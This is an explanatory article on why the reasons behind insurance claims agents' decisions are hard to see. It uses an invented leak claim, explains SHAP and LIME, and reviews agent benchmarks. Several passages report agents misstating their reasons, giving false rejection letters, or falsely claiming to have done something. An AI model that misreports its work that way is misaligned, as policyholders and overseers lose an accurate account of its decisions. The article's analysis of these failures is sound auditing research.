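# Why the Reasons Behind an AI Agent's Decisions Are Hard to See: Rejected Claims and Escalated Cases

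## Claims agents and the three meanings of "reason"

An insurance claims agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to process a policyholder's claim. The agent reads the claim file, looks up the policy and queries other software. Then it pays the claim, rejects it or passes it to a person. It chooses most of these steps as it goes, based on what the earlier ones turned up. Older insurance software was usually narrower. A fraud model, for instance, is a single-step classifier that takes a fixed set of facts about a claim and returns one number.

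The insurer that runs the agent, called its operator, is responsible for what the agent decides. Policyholders want to know why their claims were rejected, and US state regulators may require insurers to explain how they use such tools in claims decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a background page from the NAIC, the regulators' national association. Yet the operator often cannot explain a particular decision afterwards. This is partly because "reason" has three meanings, and an agent can give a reason in one sense while the reasons in the other two remain hidden.

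### How a claim is decided

Deciding a claim means answering a series of questions that depend on one another. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of 3,780 synthetic claims that researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities built to test language models, sorts these questions into three groups, followed by a calculation of the payout if the claim is valid. Eligibility covers whether the claimant has a valid policy and the right to claim under it. Event and causation cover what happened and what caused the loss. Coverage and exclusions concern the policy wording, including exclusions and the exceptions to them.

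Each group breaks down into small yes-or-no questions. For example, a policyholder must tell the insurer the truth when buying the policy. Whether she broke this duty may depend on whether her answers were truthful, whether she left something out on purpose or through gross negligence, whether the omission affected the insurer's decision to cover her, and whether the insurer knew the truth anyway. *InsClaimBench* contains 86,656 of these judgments, about 23 per claim.

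A claim marked "rejected" could have failed at almost any point in the chain. Even a correct payout can rest on a wrong judgment further down, as often happened when the researchers tested language models. The groups also depend on each other. For example, an insurer cannot apply an exclusion for slow leaks until someone has settled how long the leak lasted, which is a question about the event rather than the policy.

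### How an agent works through it

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a text, called the context, which contains its instructions, the claim form and whatever has come up so far. The model then produces either ordinary prose, such as a summary or a conclusion, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as fetch a policy or send a payment. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the agent has finished with the case.

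Written out, a case with *n* steps looks like this:

τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, s₁, a₂, o₂, s₂, …, aₙ, oₙ, sₙ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, which is whatever the model output. The observation oₜ is what came back, such as the text of the policy. If the model only writes prose in a step, the observation is empty. The state sₜ is the state of the context and the world outside it after the step, including the insurer's databases and the householder's floor. The whole sequence τ is the trajectory.

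The model receives only the context, cₜ, not the full state. The program draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on that context, p(aₜ₊₁ | cₜ), so a fact in the insurer's records that never entered the context cannot affect the decision. Because the draw usually involves some chance, a second run from the same context may produce a different action.

In the simplest design, the context grows as each action and observation is added to the end. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and long contexts cost money. Agents that handle long files therefore use compaction, in which a model summarizes the context so far and the summary replaces it. The original documents are still on the insurer's disk, but the agent now works from the summary. Anything the summary omitted or changed stays that way unless the agent fetches the document again.

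### Where insurers use agents in 2026

Insurers use claims agents, though probably less widely than a headline such as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* suggests. The article describes systems that read emails and scanned forms, apply policy rules, send exceptions to human adjusters and in many cases can trigger payments. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds of them using generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Only 84 of the 957 uses identified involved agents, and most of those were at an early stage, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). The survey was published in February, using answers collected earlier, and vendors have launched new products since.

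Even so, this is a change from a few years ago. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reported on 194 American home insurers. They mostly used claims models to sort incoming claims or find third parties who might owe them money. Two companies used a model to set the settlement amount, and a couple were researching how a model might help approve or deny claims.

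Allianz's Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for food that spoils during power cuts. The company's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* follows a claim for 250 Australian dollars through seven agents, which together take less than five minutes. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent protects the data. Other agents check the cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for signs of fraud and set the amount. An audit agent then summarizes the others' decisions for an employee, who decides on the payment.

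Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says there that "payout decisions are never automated". Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* instead emphasizes that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives a figure for how often handlers overrule the agents. Allianz automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims from end to end in 2025, but it describes that system as text extraction and checks against policy data, not as agents.

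Most other insurers and vendors also describe agents that prepare a case for someone else to decide. Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI sorts documents and flags possible fraud, while staff keep the authority to decide, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. CIOL's *OutSystems Brings Agentic AI Into Insurance Claims Processing* describes a product for car insurers in which agents take the accident report and check the policy, while adjusters determine coverage, liability and payment. By contrast, the software vendor LUMIQ advertises a motor claims agent that settles a claim itself or refers it to an adjuster. LUMIQ also says its agents have been deciding real cases for more than a year, but its press release is weak evidence for this.

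Having a human make the final decision does not solve the problem of reasons. The Allianz employee who decides on payment receives a summary that an AI agent wrote. If the summary is wrong about the case, the employee will start with the same mistake and keep it unless something prompts them to check the file.

### An invented case: the leak

The following case is invented. Its agent may reject claims without asking anyone, which is more authority than Allianz says it gives to Nemo.

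A policyholder claims $8,400 for floor damage from a leak. Her policy covers leaks but excludes those lasting 14 days or more. She sends the claim form with a report from her plumber, who wrote that the leak "may" have begun weeks earlier. The agent handles the claim in nine steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the claim form | The damaged floor and the $8,400 |
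| 2 | Fetches the policy (tool call) | The policy wording, with the 14-day exclusion |
| 3 | Summarises the plumber's report | A statement that the leak began weeks ago |
| 4 | Checks past claims (tool call) | The householder's claims history |
| 5 | Gets a fraud score (tool call) | One number from a single-step classifier |
| 6 | Compacts the context | A short summary in place of everything so far |
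| 7 | Applies the exclusion | The conclusion that the policy does not cover this leak |
| 8 | Rejects the claim (tool call) | A confirmation from the claims system |
| 9 | Writes the letter | A text that cites the exclusion |

The error enters at step 3. The plumber wrote that the leak may have begun weeks ago, but the agent's summary states this as fact. A phone call might have settled the question. For a few steps the original report is still in the context next to the summary, and the model could in principle notice the mismatch. After step 6 it has only the compacted version, which presents the long leak as fact. The reasoning at step 7 follows correctly from that version, because a leak that began weeks ago has lasted 14 days or more, and so the exclusion applies.

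So a mistake about the event appears as a ruling about coverage. Anyone who checks the ruling against the policy will find that the agent read the clause correctly.

### Ground, cause and stated reason

Why did the agent reject the claim? There are three ways to take the question.

A request for the reason may be a request for the *ground*, meaning the rule and the facts that would justify the decision, whether or not they produced it. Here the ground would be the policy's 14-day exclusion and a leak that lasted at least 14 days. Nobody has established that the leak lasted that long, so on this file the rejection lacks a sufficient ground.

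A request for the reason may also be a request for the *cause*, which is whatever in the run would have changed the decision if it had been different. Suppose someone put "may have begun" back into the step 3 summary and reran the rest of the case, and the agent asked for an inspection instead of rejecting the claim. The wording of the summary was then a cause of the rejection. The exclusion in the policy was also a cause, since the agent would presumably have paid without it. Looking at the policy and the pipe is enough to find the ground, but finding the cause requires looking at the run.

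The *stated reason* is the explanation the agent writes for its decision, whether in its working text, a log note or a letter. The letter to the householder, for example, cites the exclusion for leaks lasting 14 days or more.

That letter is partly right about the cause, since the exclusion did contribute to the decision at step 7. But it leaves out how the long leak came to count as a fact, which is what the householder would want to dispute.

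Small changes to the story can make the three differ even more. Suppose an inspector visits after the rejection and finds rot indicating that the leak had lasted six weeks. The rejection now has a good ground. But the agent never had the inspector's findings, and the cause is still a word that changed at step 3. The insurer has reached the right result by luck, and the next householder whose plumber writes "may" could lose a valid claim in the same way.

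Suppose instead that the fraud score was high, and that the agent would have rejected the claim regardless of the policy's terms on leaks. The letter could be identical, but the rule it gives as the reason would have played no part in the decision.

The error can also occur in the letter explaining the decision. Suppose a plumber wrote explicitly that the leak was six weeks old, and the agent rejected the claim on that basis but sent a letter citing late reporting. The decision has a ground, and that ground caused it, but the householder receives a false account of both.

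Which of the three matters depends on who is asking. A householder who appeals will argue about the ground, while an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the cause. The reason available to both of them is the stated one.

### The twin case that the agent escalates

In a second invented case, another householder has the same policy, claims the same $8,400 and sends a plumber's report in the same words. This time the agent passes the claim to a claims handler instead of paying or rejecting it, a step known as escalation. Its note reads "needs review".

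The same three questions apply to escalation. The file contains a good ground for it, because the claim depends on how long the leak lasted and the plumber was not sure. But the note does not mention the leak, so the handler cannot tell whether the plumber's uncertainty caused the escalation. The cause may equally have been the fraud score, a standing instruction to pass on every claim above a certain amount, or a policy database that failed to respond. She should ring the plumber if the cause was his uncertainty, or bring in the fraud team if it was the fraud score, but if the database was down she could just run the case again.

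She also receives whatever the agent wrote while handling the claim. If its summary of the report contains the same error as before, she will read in the file that the leak began weeks ago and may well reject the claim herself.

### What the operator sees by default

For the rejected claim, the operator has an outcome in the claims system and a copy of the letter. For the escalated claim, the operator has a change of status and two words. There may also be a log.

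A log's usefulness depends on what it records. A basic log lists the tool calls and their times: the policy lookup, the claims history, the fraud score and the rejection. In steps 3, 6 and 7 of the leak case, the agent only wrote text and called no tools, so this log has no entry for the summary that changed the plumber's meaning, the compaction that removed his report or the application of the exclusion. Some platforms discard such text on purpose. Khaleej Times' *Al Wathba Insurance goes live with agentic AI* (2026) describes a system at an insurer in the United Arab Emirates that keeps audit trails but does not store prompts (what the model received) or outputs (what it wrote).

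Expectations are moving toward fuller records. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), an account of a meeting of American insurance regulators, says that when an agent oversteps a boundary, the insurer should be able to reconstruct what it did. Allianz and the AI company Anthropic are developing systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources. In the leak case, such a log would give the operator much more information, including a reference to the plumber's report, but if the agent writes the rationale, it is still a stated reason.

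## Why explanations of classifiers do not carry over to agents

Researchers developed the best-known methods for explaining AI decisions before agents were common. These methods suit single-step classifiers, like the fraud model that supplies a score in the leak case. They involve changing a classifier's inputs and measuring how its output changes. This works because the inputs form a fixed list, one function connects them to the output, and running that function again takes little compute and gives an exact result. Agents usually have none of these properties.

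### What makes a classifier checkable

A fraud model's inputs, or features, might be the amount claimed, the date of the report and the number of past claims. The model is a function, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ), where each x is a feature and y is the score. Nothing outside this list of features can affect y. An insurer that keeps the feature values and the version of the model can reproduce any past score. It can also find out what the score would have been with an earlier report date, by changing that feature and running f again.

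*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned this into a general method called LIME. LIME makes thousands of variants of the case to be explained by randomly removing parts of it, such as words from a text. It runs the classifier on every variant and fits a weighted sum to the results, with variants close to the original counting for more. The weights in this sum are the explanation, which describes how the classifier behaves near this one case and may be wrong elsewhere. For a model made of 1,000 decision trees, an explanation using 5,000 variants took less than three seconds on a laptop.

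### Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on somewhat arbitrary choices, such as how quickly the influence of distant variants fades. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a more principled way to divide a score among the features. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the earnings.

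Let F be the set of all features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the average score when the features in S have the claimant's values and the others vary as they do across all claims. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is how much the average score changes when someone who knows the features in S also learns feature i. The fraction in front weights these differences so that φᵢ is their average over every order in which one could learn the features.

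Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The contributions plus the average score equal the actual score. A feature missing from the case contributes nothing. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other features are present, its contribution cannot fall.

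Consider an invented model that scores claims for rejection:

score = 0.10 + 0.30 × (late report) + 0.25 × (two or more past claims) + 0.20 × (no invoice)

Each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. Across all claims, 20% have a late report, 10% come from someone with two or more past claims, and 30% lack an invoice. The average score is therefore 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.025 + 0.06 = 0.245. A claimant who reported late and has no invoice, but has fewer than two past claims, scores 0.60. The Shapley values must add up to the difference, 0.355.

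Someone who knows nothing about this claimant expects a score of 0.245. If they learn that the report was late, they expect 0.485, an increase of 0.24. If they already knew that the invoice was missing, learning about the late report would raise their expectation from 0.385 to 0.625, again by 0.24. The order makes no difference because this model only adds up its features. If the features are also independent of each other, a feature's Shapley value in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

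| Feature | This claimant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.24 |
| Two or more past claims | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.025 |
| No invoice | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.14 |

The order matters when features interact. Suppose the model added another 0.10 to claims that were both late and without an invoice. The late report would then move the expected score by 0.264 if one learned of it before the missing invoice, and by 0.32 if afterwards. Its Shapley value would be the average of the two, 0.292.

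The explanation also depends on what the claim is compared with. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions in use that "turn off" a feature in different ways. Some average over the data, as above, while others substitute the value from a chosen baseline case. If the baseline is a claim with none of the three features, the same score of 0.60 breaks down into 0.10 for the baseline, 0.30 for the late report and 0.20 for the missing invoice, and the claims history now contributes nothing. Both breakdowns are correct, but the first explains why the score is higher than average, and the second explains why it is higher than the score of a claim with no warning signs.

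### Reason codes

An insurer can rank these contributions and turn the largest ones into reason codes, which are short standard phrases for the factors that counted against someone. This claimant would get "late report" and "no invoice". Her claims history would not appear because it lowered the score.

American lenders do something similar when they refuse credit. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, accepts, as one method, picking the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. But they must name the factors the system actually scored, even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. These rules cover credit, not insurance claims,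 but they show that a reason code can report the cause of a decision.

The explanation does not supply a ground for rejecting the claim. The late report adds 0.24 to the score whether or not the policy allows the insurer to reject late claims, because the calculation does not include the policy. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of the classifier was accurate, but it showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is a bad reason because the word has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

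The claimant also cannot learn from a Shapley value what would have changed the result. Suppose the insurer rejects every claim that scores above 0.50. An invoice would have lowered her score by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.40, and the insurer would not have rejected her claim. The Shapley value for the missing invoice is only 0.14, because it is measured against the average claimant and not against the same claimant with an invoice. But the insurer can easily find the effect of the invoice by running the model again with only that feature changed.

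### What an agent changes

A claims agent has no fixed set F. In the leak case, the agent started with the claim form and fetched the policy, the claims history and the fraud score itself. On another run it might skip the claims history or ask for a photograph. The most important information may be something the agent never looked for. A call to the plumber might have settled how long the leak lasted, but a breakdown of the agent's inputs would not show that this call was missing. A classifier can also lack an important fact, but it lacks the same fact for every claim, so the insurer can find the gap once and fix it.

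An agent's possible outputs also change from step to step. A fraud score always means the same thing, so it makes sense to ask why one claim scored higher than average. In the leak case, the agent was choosing words for a summary at step 3 and deciding whether an exclusion applied at step 7. There is no average step 7 to compare that decision with, because on another claim the agent may have been working on a different question at step 7, or may have finished at step 5.

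In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask why an agent took a particular action at a given point, given the alternatives it had. They accept that SHAP or LIME could help explain a single step. But the explanation would also need a record of the agent's state and the actions it considered, and a way to combine the explanations of single steps into an account of the whole run.

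Combining them is hard because each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. Suppose someone calculated Shapley values for the agent's input at step 7. The highest scores would presumably go to the exclusion and to the statement that the leak began weeks ago. Those scores would be correct for step 7, but the agent itself wrote that statement at step 3 and carried it through the compaction at step 6. In an explanation of step 7 alone, the statement appears as a fact about the claim, which is how the agent treated it.

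The analyst could instead vary the plumber's report, where the trouble started. But changing the report may alter the summary, the tool calls and all the text that follows. If the analyst keeps the later text fixed, the change cannot affect step 7, because the agent no longer has the report by then. If the analyst lets the later text change too, the agent has to redo the rest of the claim for every variant.

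These re-runs are expensive and inexact. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on tasks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service for about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. At that price, running the 5,000 variants in the LIME example would cost about $9,000 for one decision, although a simple claim would probably cost less per run. The researchers also found that some providers replaced one model with another under the same name without notice. An insurer that stored every input could therefore still be unable to run the agent that made the decision.

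### Shapley values for an agent's tools

One can keep the Shapley formula by choosing different players. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses the agent's tools as the players. The method runs the agent with all its tools and then with various subsets of them. A separate model that compares the meaning of texts measures v(S), the similarity between the answer with only the tools in S and the answer with all of them.

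Horovicz tested this on simple questions with a known right tool, using eight tools including a calculator, a stock price service and a Wikipedia search. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. When the agent also had four irrelevant tools, the expected tool still ranked first for six of seven questions.

So the method can find which tool mattered for a simple question. Explaining one answer from an agent with eight tools takes about 130 runs of the agent, and the number roughly doubles with each further tool unless the analyst samples a smaller share of the subsets. Horovicz also notes that the method covers a single question and answer and ignores the order of the calls.

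For the leak claim, the choice of players is a bigger problem. The policy lookup, the claims history and the fraud score would each get a share of the credit for the rejection, but the summary at step 3 and the compaction at step 6 would get none because they weren't tool calls. The measure of similarity may also be too coarse, because letters approving and rejecting a claim can share most of their wording.

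### An experiment with both kinds of system

Chaduvula and colleagues tried explanation methods on classifiers and on agents in the same study. The two classifiers, a logistic regression that adds up weights for words and short phrases and a small neural network, sorted job advertisements into information technology jobs and others. The researchers measured how well the most important features kept their ranking when the input changed slightly, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The logistic regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61.

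The abstract cites only the 0.86 as evidence that attribution gives stable rankings for classifiers. Judging by the 0.61, the rankings can be much less stable even when a model makes a single prediction. A method could also produce the same wrong ranking every time, so stability does not show that a ranking is accurate.

The agents worked on two existing sets of test tasks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent plays an airline's customer service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a policy document, so the work is fairly similar to handling claims. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini completed 28 of the 50 tasks. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require finding information on the web, and an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed two of them.

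Another model, GPT-5, read the full record of each run and checked it against six rubrics, each describing a kind of mistake. It answered yes or no for each rubric without being told whether the run had succeeded. The researchers then compared how often each mistake appeared in failed and successful runs. They did not calculate Shapley values for the steps of these runs.

They also tried to connect the two halves of the study. They trained a logistic regression to predict each airline run's success from its six yes-or-no labels, then applied SHAP to that model. The last column of the table gives the average size of each label's contribution, regardless of direction.

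| Mistake that GPT-5 looked for (airline tasks) | Failed runs | Successful runs | Average SHAP size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions do not fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Inconsistent tracking of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Invalid tool calls | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Failure to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
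| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

An agent has inconsistent state tracking when its idea of the situation no longer matches the facts, for example because it has mixed up two bookings. This was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents that attempted more also made more small, fixable mistakes. SHAP ranked the two almost equally because the average size of a SHAP value does not show whether a mistake goes with failure or success.

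On the web tasks, GPT-5 found a wrong choice of tool in 48.4% of the failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. The researchers call this kind of mistake decisive, but with only two successful runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarize what tends to go wrong across many runs but cannot locate the failure in a particular run, whereas rubrics applied to the full record can.

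### How much the experiment supports

According to the abstract, inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". This is a relative figure. Runs with the mistake succeeded 37.5% of the time and runs without it 73.5%, a gap of 36 percentage points. "Reduces" is too strong, because nobody introduced or removed the mistake to test its effect. Hard tasks might cause both the mistake and the failure. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the results are mainly correlations.

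The samples are small and the reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. The percentages for state tracking match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's table of results gives 22 failures and 28 successes. If three failed runs were wrongly counted as successes, the gap could be from 27 to 55 points, depending on which three. Even without that correction, the usual rough estimate of statistical uncertainty puts the gap between about 8 and 64 points. State tracking also gave the most striking result of six rubrics, and a result that stands out among several tends to look stronger than it is.

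Some of the failures that Chaduvula and colleagues counted may have been correct decisions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the agent's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. With these tasks excluded, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A faulty database could both make an agent's record look inconsistent and cause the run to be marked as a failure.

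The labels are also uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a model's labels against human annotators' labels on runs not used to write the rubric, and Kapoor and colleagues examined a sample of flagged runs by hand. Chaduvula and colleagues report no such check and leave human evaluation to future work. In their study, GPT-5 labeled each run only once, so although they measure how stable attribution is on job advertisements, they give no comparable figure for the rubrics they recommend instead.

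The comparison with SHAP was also bound to favor the rubrics. The researchers applied SHAP after each run had been reduced to six yes-or-no labels, which did not record the steps or their order, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. They never applied attribution to the text an agent was given at a single step, so the experiment cannot show that this would fail. It also has no bearing on the attribution methods that others have designed for agents' steps.

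The case against applying SHAP or LIME to agents unchanged therefore depends less on these results than on the fact that agents choose their own inputs and write some of them. That would be true even if every figure in the table were different.

Reading the full record has one clear advantage in a case like the leak, which is that it can show the insurer where to look. Given the plumber's report and the agent's summary of it, a model checking for inconsistent state tracking might detect that "may have begun" had become "began" and flag step 3. The insurer would still need a re-run to find out whether the changed wording caused the rejection.

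## How errors build up and stay hidden across the steps of a decision

An agent decides a claim by combining small judgments into a single yes or no. The decision can therefore be correct even when the agent misjudged part of the claim, or wrong even when nearly every judgment was sound.

### How judgments combine

In *InsClaimBench*, the set of synthetic claims introduced earlier, experts wrote formulas that turn the yes-or-no judgments into a decision. In the published example, the insurer pays only if all three groups of questions come out in the claimant's favor:

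pay = eligibility ∧ event ∧ coverage

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Exclusions have a formula of their own:

exclusion blocks payment = e ∧ k ∧ v ∧ ¬z

The situation described in the exclusion must have occurred (e), it must be connected to the loss (k), the clause must be legally valid (v), and no exception can restore the cover (z).

For the leak claim, e is the statement that the leak lasted 14 days or more. Suppose the file clearly shows that the leak damaged the floor, the clause is valid, no exception applies and the householder is otherwise entitled to payment. The decision then depends on e alone, so the agent's mistake at step 3 is enough to cause the rejection. If the claim involved 23 judgments, which is about the benchmark's average, the agent would have made 22 correctly and scored 95.7%, even though its rejection lacked a sufficient ground.

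Now suppose the householder's policy had expired before the leak. The insurer should reject the claim whatever the value of e, so the same mistake doesn't change the decision, and anyone who checks the decision will find it correct. Mistakes can also cancel out. An agent that wrongly finds a long leak and then wrongly finds an exception for it will pay the claim, as it would have without either mistake.

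### Six models on 3,780 claims

The researchers tested six language models on car, property and health claims. One of the six, GPT-5.6-Sol, also wrote the claim files, and the expert formulas supplied the correct answers. When another model wrote the files instead, the accuracy of the payout decisions changed by at most 1.09 percentage points.

Four claims experts checked about a tenth of the material without seeing the answers. They matched 93.99% of the answers on individual rules and 96.79% of the payout decisions, which suggests that most of the answers are right. However, they got every rule right in 92.46% of claims, so all their mistakes, about 6% of their judgments, fell in the remaining 7.5%. They must have got roughly four-fifths of the rules wrong in those claims, which is odd. The paper does not explain this, so the 92.46% figure needs some caution.

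The models did much worse on whole claims. The fourth column of the table shows how often a model would get every rule right if its judgments were independent and equally likely to be correct.

| Model | Payout decision right | Individual rules right | All rules right, if errors were independent | All rules right, observed | Decision right, at least one rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05% | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% | 48.20% |
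| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29% | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% | 51.03% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% | 54.63% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% | 54.15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% | 67.49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% | 61.85% |

Kimi-K2.6 made the most correct decisions but judged every rule correctly on the fewest claims. It misjudged at least one rule in about 84% of its correct decisions, compared with 60% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In 1.98% to 5.05% of claims, depending on the model, the models made the wrong decision despite judging every rule correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol made the wrong decision on about one in seven of the claims where it judged every rule correctly.

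The models were less accurate when the amount also had to be right. They gave both the correct decision and the correct amount in 47.54% to 73.15% of claims.

### How small error rates compound

If a model judges each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n rules of a claim right with probability pⁿ. GPT-5.6-Sol's per-rule accuracy was 0.9548, and each claim had about 23 rules, so the expected share of claims with every rule judged correctly is 0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35. The observed share was 0.369. The model was wrong on fewer than one rule in 20 but made at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of claims.

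The same calculation for Kimi-K2.6 gives 0.07, but the model got every rule right in 0.147 of claims, about twice as many, so its errors must cluster in certain claims. Part of the gap arises because claims range from about 14 rules for critical illness to 28 for property, and short claims are easier to get completely right. Repeating the calculation for each type of insurance raises the estimate to 0.09, which still leaves most of the gap.

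DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's errors were much more clustered. It was less accurate than Kimi-K2.6 on individual rules but got every rule right almost twice as often. Many of its errors concerned the same few questions, including one property rule that it got wrong in 76.56% of the relevant claims. GPT-5.6-Sol's errors were not independent either, despite the close match. It got one property rule, on whether an exclusion covered an expense, wrong 44% of the time.

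An insurer cannot use an agent's accuracy on single questions to work out how often the agent gets a whole claim right, so it has to count the claims the agent got right.

All six models did worst on questions about the event and its cause, which is where the agent went wrong in the leak case. They got 70.21% to 75.58% of these questions right, while the human experts did better on them than on any other group, with 97.61%. For five of the six models, mistakes about the event also came with a wrong decision least often, so they were the hardest to notice from the outcome. When GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged the event, its final decision was wrong 42.25% of the time, compared with 62.63% for mistakes about eligibility and 59.05% for mistakes about coverage.

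### Correct rejections with a wrong judgment behind them

*InsClaimBench* also tests what happens when the facts change. The researchers altered selected facts in a claim to reverse the answer to a particular rule, and left unrelated facts alone. This produced 3,405 pairs, each an original claim and its variant.

Models often failed to carry the change through. When the new facts reversed the correct answer for a whole group, such as coverage, models that had judged the group correctly in the original claim got it wrong in the variant 28.57% to 39.98% of the time. Even when a model judged all the changed rules correctly and had the original amount right, it gave the wrong amount for the variant in 8.69% to 18.89% of pairs. These figures are based on 848 to 2,027 pairs per model.

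The researchers also looked for errors hidden behind correct payouts. They examined pairs in which the correct answer for at least one group changed but the correct payout did not, and the model got the payout right both times. Gemini-3.8-Flash had misjudged a group whose answer changed in 27.41% of its pairs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had done so in 68.03%. Each model had only 111 to 147 such pairs, so each percentage has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. The true margins are probably wider, because variants of one claim resemble each other.

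If the published formula holds for the other insurance products, nearly all of these pairs must be rejected claims. When the answer for a group changes, the claim fails on that group in one of the two versions, so the payout in that version is zero. The amount is the same in both versions, so the other payout must be zero too. The model was therefore right to pay nothing but wrong about the question that the new facts had changed. A rejection letter based on its answer to that question could give the policyholder a false reason for a correct decision.

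### What separate questions can show

The main limitation of these results is that the researchers asked about the rules, the groups and the decision in separate requests. Each request contained the full claim file, but the request for the decision did not include the text of the rules or the model's earlier answers about them, so the model may have reached its decision in some other way.

The mismatch shows that a model's later answers about the rules may not reflect the judgments that decided the claim. If an insurer asks the model after the rejection whether the leak lasted 14 days, the model will make a new judgment, which may differ from the one the agent relied on. But the benchmark does not trace an agent's run, so it cannot show how often a mistake like the one at step 3 leads to a wrong rejection at step 7.

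An agent's mistakes might do more damage than these figures indicate. When requests are separate, a wrong answer to one cannot affect the next, but in the leak case the agent's statement at step 3 was part of the input for its decision. The researchers also acknowledge that the synthetic files are tidier than real ones. Every rule in the synthetic files has a true or false answer, but a plumber's report that a leak "may" have begun weeks ago supports neither.

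Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined complete runs instead. They had three models act as customer service agents on the airline tasks described earlier and on similar retail tasks. GPT-5 then checked each run for violations, such as breaking the company's policy, misstating it to the customer or falsely claiming to have done something. Between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes contained at least one violation. Excluding these runs also changed the ranking of the models. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's completion rate fell from 68% to 16%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%.

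The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes themselves and confirmed about 94%. This check could not find violations that GPT-5 had missed. The airline tasks also contain the errors that Kirgis and colleagues found. Some of the violations were misstatements to the customer that did not affect the decision. Still, it is clear that successful runs often included things an operator would want to know about.

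Training on outcomes can encourage runs that reach a correct answer despite a flawed step. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares two ways of choosing training examples for a model that answers questions by searching documents. When the choice depended only on the final answer, 40.3% of the trained model's correct answers came from runs with a flawed step. When it took the quality of each step into account, the figure was 26.8%.

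### Handovers between agents

Some insurers split the work on a claim among several agents. Allianz's Project Nemo, for example, uses seven. Each agent's result becomes the starting point for another agent, which may not have the documents the result was based on.

Suppose that in the leak case one agent reads the plumber's report and fills in a form for a second agent, which checks whether the policy covers the leak. The field for how long the leak lasted has no place for the plumber's "may have", so the first agent enters "14 days or more". It would have entered the same words if the plumber had been certain, so the second agent cannot tell that the plumber was unsure.

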